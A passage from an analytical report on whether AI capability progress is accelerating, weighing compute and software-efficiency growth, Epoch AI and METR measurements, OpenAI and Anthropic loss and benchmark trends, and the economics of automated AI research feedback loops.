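| 2 years | 32 times a year |
| 1 year | 1,000 times a year |
| 6 months | 1,000,000 times a year |

Gentler acceleration requires less growth. If each increment takes 10% less time than the one before, yearly growth has to rise from 10-fold to 13-fold, 17-fold and then 24-fold over four increments.

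At the central estimate of fiftyfold growth a year, a 1,000-fold step takes 21 months. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about software alone, it could take anywhere from 15 months to three years. That range is too wide to tell whether the next GPT-sized step should come sooner than the last one, even if we accept the rest of the derivation.

The figure of 1,000 is rough. Suppose software became about four times as efficient between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and about 14 times as efficient between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Multiplying these gains by the increases in compute gives an increase in effective compute of about 300 times for the first step and a little over 900 times for the second. Either an equal gain in capability required about three times as large an increase the second time, or the second gain was larger, as the time horizons suggest.

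### When increments get cheaper

The derivation assumes that b never changes. If b falls, progress can accelerate even when inputs grow only exponentially. For example, if inputs grow tenfold a year and three successive increments require 1,000-fold, 100-fold and tenfold rises in inputs, the waits are three years, two years and one year. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of b, b has to fall a long way to shorten the wait much. For each wait to be 10% shorter than the last, b must fall from 1,000 to about 500 and then to about 270. If b rises, as it would for equal cuts in total loss near the floor, progress slows even though inputs keep multiplying.

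Two OpenAI models show that the amount of pretraining needed for a gain in capability can fall sharply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. The scores in Epoch AI's own table are slightly closer together, at 128.8 and 147.1. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 eleven months later. At the old pace of 6 points a year, a gain of 18 points would have taken three years.

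The gain still took computing power, but some of that computing moved from pretraining to later training, and some from training to answering questions. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage, so two models can have the same loss after very different amounts of total training. A reasoning model like o3 also uses more computing power on each question it answers.

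The total cost still seems to have dropped. Before September 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million while the cost of refining it stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The example leaves out the experiments developers needed to make the techniques work, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once these are included.

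Later training stages can grow quickly without adding much to total compute only while they are small. Suppose they start at 1% of pretraining compute and grow tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites as one estimate. After four months they use 10% as much compute as pretraining, and after eight months they equal it. Another tenfold rise in the later stages would then make total training compute more than five times as large. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last not much more than another year.

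We can count ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index as one increment and measure how much training compute grows during it. If compute grows fivefold a year throughout, an increment at 6 points a year takes 20 months, during which compute rises about 15-fold. At 14 points a year, it takes under nine months, and compute rises only about threefold. The pace more than doubled, and each increment came with less growth in compute, even though compute kept growing at the same annual rate.

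This calculation is crude because it assumes that the points are equal and ignores compute for experiments and for running the models. If anything, it understates the drop. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, far less than growth of fivefold a year would have produced.

Publicly downloadable models give more direct evidence about progress at a fixed level of pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and their base models' log-perplexity. At equal log-perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their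 progress came from something other than better pretraining.

Ivanov got much the same result with web text, computer code and other kinds of text. He is unsure whether it carries over to the closed models of the leading laboratories. More importantly for this report, he did not measure how much compute each developer used after pretraining. The 6.9 points could come from more efficient methods, from more compute for the same methods, or from both, and only more efficient methods would reduce the compute needed for an increment.

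The derivation therefore still holds in a weaker form. Acceleration needs either inputs that grow super-exponentially or increments that keep requiring less input. A single reduction in the input required speeds up progress only once. For the time between increments to keep shrinking, developers would have to keep finding new reductions, each lowering the requirement further. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was one large reduction, but one case is weak evidence that more will follow.

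### Software is both a product and an input

When an increment takes less computation than before, whether the derivation still holds depends on what we count as an input. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. By that definition, needing less computation for an increment is an improvement in software, which effective compute includes. So someone who counts effective compute can say that the increment still takes the same amount of input and that inputs have grown faster.

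The claim that acceleration needs super-exponential inputs is then true by definition, as it is when we measure progress in effective compute. If we count only hardware, data and people as inputs, the claim is empirical, and the reasoning models look like an exception to it, at least for a while.

Both ways of counting are legitimate and useful. Effective compute describes how capable a model a laboratory can train, but not the resources the laboratory used to get there, because it includes software efficiency, which researchers must also produce. They do so by having ideas and using computing power to test them, so software efficiency is an output of research as well as an input to training.

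For example, suppose a laboratory gets one increment with ten times as many chips and software that is 100 times as efficient, and that developing the software took three times as many researchers as before. The increment required 1,000 times as much effective compute or, in raw inputs, ten times as many chips and three times as many researchers. Listing both the 1,000-fold rise in effective compute and the threefold rise in researchers would count the researchers' work twice, because the 1,000 already includes it.

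The two counts can differ widely. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the language-model start-up Magic, describes a base model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the leading open models of 2026, with about a fiftieth of the operations. That is around half the number OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it costs about $500,000. Measured by the hardware in the final run, the progress in pretraining from GPT-3 to a leading open model of 2026 took no extra compute, but it did take six years of research across the industry.

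The two kinds of input are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate how a company probably measures its software gains. The company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3 times.

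But some new methods work better at larger scale. If the company had tried its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the measured gain comes from extra hardware, though the company counts it as software progress. Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies compare models a few months apart, but it is large when someone credits a method with everything it achieves after a 1,000-fold rise in compute.

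An experiment by Patel and Han suggests how much can depend on scale. They took the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

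Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, tenfold a year, would give a million-fold gain over the same period. The experiment left out reasoning techniques and everything the companies keep secret, and GPT-4 used about two million times as much compute as the models tested. Patel and Han add that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that no test on small models can detect. The results give a low estimate for pretraining at small scale and don't contradict faster progress at the frontier. They show that a figure for software progress means little without the scale at which it was measured.

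The distinction matters for acceleration because software and raw inputs need not grow in the same way. If each doubling of research inputs brings the same number of software doublings, and research inputs grow exponentially, then software efficiency also grows exponentially and nothing accelerates. That roughly describes research by people, whose numbers depend on hiring and budgets. Once AI systems do the research, better software also supplies more researchers, so effective compute could grow super-exponentially even if nobody bought chips any faster. This feedback is the main reason to take acceleration seriously, since no company could sustain acceleration for long through spending alone.

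### How fast inputs are growing now

| Input | Latest growth rate | Is the rate rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times a year (90% range 4 to 6) | Roughly steady since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times a year | No sign of it |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | No, down from about 6 times in 2023 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year | Uneven: nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled |
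| Software efficiency | About 10 times a year (80% range 2 to 50) | Possibly, but too uncertain to tell |

The hardware figures come from Epoch AI's dashboard and are consistent with each other. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar rises 1.49-fold, compute would grow 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from higher spending, with a small part from better chips.

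Spending cannot grow this fast for long. If the largest training run cost $500 million in 2025 and the cost kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run would cost over $260 billion in 2030. That is the cost of holding the growth rate constant, and the derivation requires a *rising* rate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That 1.8-fold increase is much slower than the trend in training costs.

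New chips give the most reason to doubt that hardware will bring acceleration. The computing power that manufacturers sell each quarter is still growing exponentially, but at well under half the 2023 rate. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for some time, because a developer can use a larger share of its chips for one run or train for longer, but neither can increase forever. Without faster chip production, growth in training compute should eventually slow towards the growth rate of the total stock of chips.

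Growth in training data may slow down too. The data grew 33-fold twice between GPT-2 and GPT-4, as its source expanded from pages linked on Reddit to a large part of the public internet. The public internet doesn't have enough text left for another increase of that size. Patel and Han note that developers now use a great deal of synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write for training. They did not test how well it replaces human-written text, but they call this a crucial question.

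That leaves software as the input whose growth is most likely to be rising. OpenAI's loss data are weak evidence of this. In the line that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the exponent of 0.05 held for OpenAI's test text, those rates would correspond to a 1.6-fold and a roughly fiftyfold rise in effective pretraining compute each year. The exponent varies with the kind of text, so neither number deserves much weight by itself, but the difference between them is large.

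Even so, the fast stretch may partly reflect catching up, like the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pretraining. Chips and better methods kept accumulating during that time. A company that returns to pretraining after such a pause can make several years' worth of gains in a few months, without any lasting change in how fast its inputs grow. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much compute OpenAI used to pretrain each of the 13 models.

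## Testing whether progress has accelerated since 2024

On most measures of coding and mathematics, AI progress sped up in 2024. Progress also sped up in Anthropic's models in late 2025 and in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026. In each case, progress seems to have switched from one steady pace to a faster one, but the records are not yet long enough to show whether the pace is still rising.

A test for acceleration has five steps, and their order matters because someone who starts with a favourite cause can nearly always find a bend in the data that seems to fit it.

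1. Fix the scale, the dates and the set of models before looking at the results.
2. Fit several curves to the early data, some straight and some bent, and compare how well they predict the later data.
3. If a bent curve wins, check whether the pace changed once or keeps changing.
4. Repeat the test for each laboratory, because the industry's trend can bend when one company overtakes another.
5. Look for causes, and work out what each of them predicts.

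### Fixing the dates

Epoch AI's scores for successive record-holders on its Capabilities Index show how much the choice of dates matters. The best score rose from 144.63 on 31 March 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 158.55 on 5 March 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a rate of 15 points a year. To see whether the pace changed during this period, we have to choose a date at which to divide it.

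| Dividing point | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025, score 150.00) | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025, score 150.29) | 10.9 | 20.2 |

The pace of progress looks unchanged if we divide the data at GPT-5, but appears to nearly double if we divide at GPT-5 Pro. The two models' scores differ by 0.29 points, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5 Pro runs from 148.88 to 152.47. An analyst who picks the dividing date after seeing the scores can get either answer. A line fitted through all the models depends less on any one of them, but it still depends on where the data start and stop.

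### Comparing curves on data they have not seen

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by their forecasts. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date (June 2024 for the Capabilities Index) and measured how far its forecasts were from the scores of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process until the data ran out.

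They tried eight curves. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepen continuously. The mildest of these bends very slightly, and the most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The researchers applied these to four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. They found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on the first three, where the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had.

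The finding held up when the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One filled in the days between releases, so that a company could not seem to progress faster just by releasing models more often. But on any single measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, though it provides only weak evidence about the shape of the speedup.

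The two-line curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. By 2026 the researchers knew that reasoning models were the key development, but nobody forecasting in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for them. Testing on later data guards against a curve that is too flexible, but not against choosing the curve's form after seeing what happened.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, converts the same benchmark into task lengths and also finds that one curve fits very well between June 2023 and February 2026, although it relies on a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. WeirdML gives an AI system only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work, which may be why progress on it didn't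 speed up. The other three measures consist mostly of coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may have sped up without being detected, because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

The date of the speedup is less certain than its existence. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration of the Capabilities Index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A jump in capability could explain the early date. Suppose the best score rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 3.3 points in September 2024, and then rises by 14 points a year. If we extend the faster line backwards, it meets the slower one in April. An analyst who allows for a change of slope but not a jump will therefore tend to date the change too early, and might then rule out the real cause because it came after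 that date.

### The time horizon

Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon also grew 40% faster from October 2024. Earlier, in the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, METR had compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, which means the time horizon doubled at a steady rate over that period.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives rounded horizons for several models. With METR's 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, they imply these doubling times:

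| Period | Growth of the time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 3.0 |

Each doubling time is shorter than the last, which looks like continuing acceleration. The drop from 6.3 to 3.7 months is large and probably real, but the drop from 3.7 to 3.0 could easily be noise. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was eight hours instead of twelve, the last figure becomes 4.2 months and the trend has slowed. But METR also estimates GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and with that value the last two figures become 4.5 and 2.5 months, a much sharper acceleration.

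The time-horizon scale may understate the speedup. Most of the growth from 4 to 40 minutes fell in the range where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length, while all the growth since o1 has been where it rises faster. Measured by Fithian's difficulty, progress after 2024 would have sped up by more than the doubling times suggest.

The time horizon is of little use for measuring progress over the rest of 2026. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the time horizon doubles every three months, it grows from 12 hours to 16 in about five weeks.

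### Telling a change of slope from a curve that keeps steepening

A two-slope fit has a simple form. Let y be capability, t time, and T the date of the break. Then

before T: y = a + b·t

after T: y = a + b·T + J + m·b·(t − T)

The starting level is a, the old pace is b, J is any jump at the break, and m is the factor by which the pace rises. A gain of D points takes D/b years before the break and D/(m·b) years after it. If the new pace, m·b, is 14 points a year, each ten-point gain after the break takes 8.6 months.

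This is a one-time speedup, which is all the curve can represent because each of its two parts is straight. Fitting it to data that keep steepening would still give two straight lines, so a good fit doesn't show that acceleration has stopped. A large m doesn't show that acceleration is continuing either, because m compares only two paces. Showing that would require at least a third pace, faster than the second, measured on the same scale and for the same group of developers.

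Suppose that from September 2024 the index either rose steadily at 14 points a year, or began at that pace and then took 10% less time for each ten-point gain than for the one before. The two paths would be very close at first, so the acceleration would initially be hard to notice.

| Months after the break | Steady pace (points gained) | Each increment 10% faster (points gained) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 10 | 10 |
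| 17.1 | 20 | 21.2 |
| 25.7 | 30 | 34 |

A leading model's score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the gap becomes visible only about two years after the break. Epoch AI's study came out after 19 months, when the gap would have been less than two points, so even the most careful methods could not have detected an acceleration this small.

Stronger acceleration would have shown up by now. For example, we can rule out that each ten-point increment took half as long as the one before, because the index would then have gone to infinity in February 2026.

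A series of breaks can also add up to continuing acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that several straight lines, each steeper than the last, practically form a super-exponential curve. So whether a break occurred in 2024 matters less than whether a second one followed. The best places to look for a second break are two companies' records from 2026.

### Anthropic since October 2025

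From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic, read internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the public part of their findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

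The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes reports in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

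A single very good model could produce a result like this without any lasting change of pace. Mythos, Anthropic's line of models above its Opus line, is the obvious candidate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But METR's chart also includes unreleased models, and they continue the steeper climb. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a single jump, and that much seems right.

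dprkay used Claude to redraw the chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the earlier one, also matches the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, gives 1.69. These are rough refits of a few noisy points, but they show that the estimated speedup depends on how much of the progress we credit to one large model. dprkay guesses that the speedup was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 more recently, which would be a second bend, but the data are too thin to confirm it.

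The estimate also falls, to a ratio of 1.4, when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 is an error in the baseline. The second explanation would mean that other companies' scores overstate what their models can do.

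### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's log-perplexity data show the sharpest break of all. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with log-perplexity falling by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.05 takes two years and three months at the earlier rate and under four months at the later one. METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup from about seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

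The old rate averages two very different periods. OpenAI introduced GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 to about 0.91 in at most 15 months, or at least 0.06 a year. If we date GPT-3.5 from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the rate was about 0.28 a year, faster than any rate since. Log-perplexity then barely changed over the next two years. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a log-perplexity of about 0.902, only 0.008 below GPT-4.

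So pretraining progress had been fast before, and it was unusually slow just before 2026. Progress in 2026 was about forty times as fast as in the flat stretch alone, but it may have been no faster than in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A factor of seven reasonably describes the fitted lines, but it is not a basis for projecting OpenAI's research progress into 2027.

A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may also have flattened the early part of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one scheme and GPT-4o used a newer one, and that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer scheme has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was. This could explain some of the flat stretch, but not the fast fall among the later models unless OpenAI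 changed schemes again.

Anthropic answered by publishing its own loss curve on 4 December. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than the others and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The two companies test on different code, so we can compare how fast their losses fall but not the losses themselves. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, so Anthropic's curve bends less.

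If pretraining at OpenAI sped up sevenfold, we would expect a change in the capability indices. METR found no break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index, the MCI. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which had less review than METR's full reports. According to Techkoll, their explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer, as reasoning models do. Benchmarks usually let models write as much as they like, while log-perplexity measures how well they predict one token at a time. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in how they use writing before they answer in some years, and mainly in prediction in others.

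Suppose, for example, that better use of long answers adds 12 points to the index in 2025 and better pretraining adds 2, and that in 2026 the contributions are reversed. Pretraining's contribution would grow sixfold, causing a sharp break in the perplexity trend, but the index would rise by 14 points in both years and show no break.

The published scores fit the first half of this hypothesis very well. GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity (about 0.876) than GPT-4o or o3 (both about 0.90), yet its score of 137 on Anthropic's index falls between GPT-4o's 127 and o3's 149. The second half is harder to check. It requires the gains from reasoning to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, and by about the right amount. This is possible, since companies do move staff and chips between the two, but the coincidence still needs an explanation. It may also be too early for the better pretraining to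 show up in the benchmarks.

### What caused the changes of pace

The best explanation for the speedup of 2024 is reinforcement learning that trained models to reason. Scores rose without any improvement in pretraining, and they rose most where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI adds that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users let them use more computing power on each question. The data can't show how much each change contributed, but all three are parts of one approach.

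There is much more disagreement about whether the same approach explains Anthropic's later speedup. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in a running thread of comments, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. On this view, the 2024 break was in OpenAI's trend, which became nearly the same as the industry's after OpenAI pulled ahead. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they show a similar one in late 2025, again a sudden doubling with a roughly straight line on each side. Neither company's progress became four times as fast, as it would have after two doublings. Anthropic may have been later to use reinforcement learning on a large scale.

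nostalgebraist also points to an inconsistency in how people explain the two breaks. Nobody credited AI agents with the break of 2024, because the agents of that time were not good enough. When a break of about the same size appeared at Anthropic a year later, many people credited it to agents straight away.

Some of METR's evidence fits this account. When the comparison covers all developers, the earlier pace already includes OpenAI's speedup, and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. But if Anthropic were only catching up, the ratio should fall nearly to 1.

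Converting Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's scale gives another reason for doubt. Between GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's index rises by 22 points and Epoch AI's by about 18, so a point on Anthropic's index is worth roughly 0.8 of a point on Epoch AI's. METR's line for Anthropic's recent models rises by 29 points a year, or about 24 on Epoch AI's scale, while the industry's best score has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models arrived. Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as the trend it was supposedly late to join. By the same conversion, its pace before October 2025 was already about 13 points a year, close to that trend. A conversion based on two models is crude, but the gap between 24 and 14 points a year is large.

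Training after pretraining was also improving Anthropic's models well before late 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. According to oaoage, they have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. nostalgebraist could reply that these were small efforts and that the large-scale version came later. Figures for how much computing power Anthropic used for reinforcement learning each quarter would settle this, but Anthropic has not published them.

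The leading alternative to a lasting acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is that several delayed gains arrived together. The LessWrong user gw (2026) calls this the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, which is where the fitted lines meet. The next large model followed five or six months later. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI could have kept this schedule without help from AI.

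If gw is right, it makes sense to average over the delay. Log-perplexity fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year. This is nearly twice the slow rate in METR's fit and about a quarter of the fast one. A company's progress should slow to something like that average once it has cleared its backlog. But gw's account explains only OpenAI, and Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 without a flat stretch before it.

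AI help with research is the explanation that matters most for an intelligence explosion, because it is the only one of these that could reinforce itself. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current speedup. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is no more than GPT-4.5 took in early 2025.

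Ruling out compute still leaves more than one possible cause. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as the largest or one of the two largest factors, and that another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. So AI help may be a better explanation for why the fast pace has continued than for why it began.

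*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why it matters whether a speedup lasts. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep progress at twice its old pace without buying chips any faster, a company needs research labour to grow faster than before. Human staff still grow at about the old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep increasing. On this argument, a straight line at double the old slope looks like a one-time speedup but can depend on a rapidly growing contribution from AI. This is a good reason not to read a straight line as proof that AI's contribution has levelled off. But the argument assumes that AI caused the speedup. If a new training method with room left to grow caused it, progress can stay at the doubled pace without extra labour.

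### The case that progress is continuing, not accelerating

Many people see the same data as a long trend continuing. In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Mythos had broken the faster trend that began in 2024. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth didn't persuade him either, because it might slow to the industry's rate now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

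The evidence for this view is stronger than the headlines of late 2026 suggest. The industry-wide indices show no new break in early 2026, and WeirdML shows no break at any time. In Ivanov's analysis, the best publicly downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, about the same as the whole industry since September 2024, although their developers lack the strongest internal agents. Developers apparently don't need such agents in-house to match the pace of the reasoning era, though they can still pay to use other companies' agents or train on their output.

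However, dprkay suspects that the indices may be biased towards straight lines because designers aim new benchmarks at the latest models. If an index treats each generation of tests as a similar step, it could hide some real acceleration. Measuring models on a fixed set of tasks avoids this, but the tasks eventually become too easy to measure newer models, as happened with METR's time horizon.

The industry's best public scores rose at a steady pace from late 2024 to early 2026, so "continuing" is accurate for that period. It's wrong for coding and mathematics if the comparison starts in 2022 or 2023, when progress was about half as fast. The evidence favours a further speedup for Anthropic since October 2025, probably by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, but outsiders cannot check the cause.

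### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Scores rise at unchanged log-perplexity, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and slow down once this training takes up most of a company's compute |
| Each company adopted it at a different time | One doubling for each company, and no second doubling at OpenAI |
| Delayed pretraining gains at OpenAI | Log-perplexity falls more slowly in 2027, while capability depends on training compute much as it did before |
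| AI help with research | Speedups follow the arrival of better internal agents at several companies, continue without extra staff or compute, and tend to grow |

Several of these predictions could be tested with data the companies already have. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI's gains came from bigger training runs. If they lie well below it, its methods improved. AI help could explain that improvement, but so could a two-year backlog of human ideas. Distinguishing these explanations would depend more on when people had the ideas than on when the models were released.

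METR's hypothesis about long answers is also easy to test by running OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the limit should follow log-perplexity, with little progress from 2023 to 2025 and a break in early 2026. If even those scores show no break, either log-perplexity on OpenAI's code has little to do with capability or the measurement is faulty.

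The best way to test whether AI help caused a speedup is to compare timing across companies. Agents good enough to speed up research reached the leading laboratories at about the same time, so if they are the main cause, Google and OpenAI should show a speedup in capability like Anthropic's within a few months of it. If only Anthropic sped up, a cause inside Anthropic is more likely. dprkay adds that the effect should be delayed, since researchers need time to learn to use a new model and training its successor takes months. A speedup that begins in the same month as an agent's arrival is therefore less likely to have been caused by it.

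None of these tests directly shows whether acceleration will continue, but the next few increments will. METR's current line for Anthropic rises 29 points a year, or ten points every 4.1 months. If that pace holds, Anthropic's best model will gain about 19 or 20 points over the next eight months. If each ten-point increment instead takes 20% less time than the one before, starting with the next one, it will gain 30. That ten-point gap is several times the usual error, so by the summer of 2027 we should be able to tell on this scale whether the pace is fast but steady or still rising at that rate, provided that Anthropic keeps publishing scores for its internal models and the benchmarks don't run out first.

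## Working out whether automated research would keep accelerating

All the records so far come from companies where people still direct the research. If AI research were fully automated, the size of the research workforce would depend on the software it had written, so past trends need not continue. Whether each increment of progress kept arriving sooner than the last would then depend on how much each addition to research improved the software.

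### Why a feedback loop alone is not enough

The small system described earlier, from Davidson and colleagues, has 200 units of input and 20 of output. It reinvests a tenth of its output, so its inputs grow by 1%. In their accelerating case, output quadruples whenever inputs double. The table compares this with a case in which output doubles.

| Inputs | Output if it quadruples | Growth of inputs | Output if it doubles | Growth of inputs |
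|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 1% | 20 | 1% |
| 400 | 80 | 2% | 40 | 1% |
| 800 | 320 | 4% | 80 | 1% |

Both systems have a feedback loop, but a system that has doubled in size must add twice as much to grow by the same percentage. If its output has also only doubled, its growth rate stays at 1%.

If these are monthly rates and reinvestment is continuous, inputs that grow at a steady 1% double every 69 months. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 50 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 months.

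For AI research, the input is all the research labour done so far, and the output is the quality of the software. Reinvestment is the research that AI systems running on that software do in the following month. The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research labour doubles once. It is 2 in the accelerating case and 1 in the steady one.

### The research equation

Economists use a standard equation to work out what determines r. Charles Jones published it in 1995 for technological progress across a whole economy, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to AI. Here A is the level of software and L is the amount of research labour. We can build the equation in three steps.

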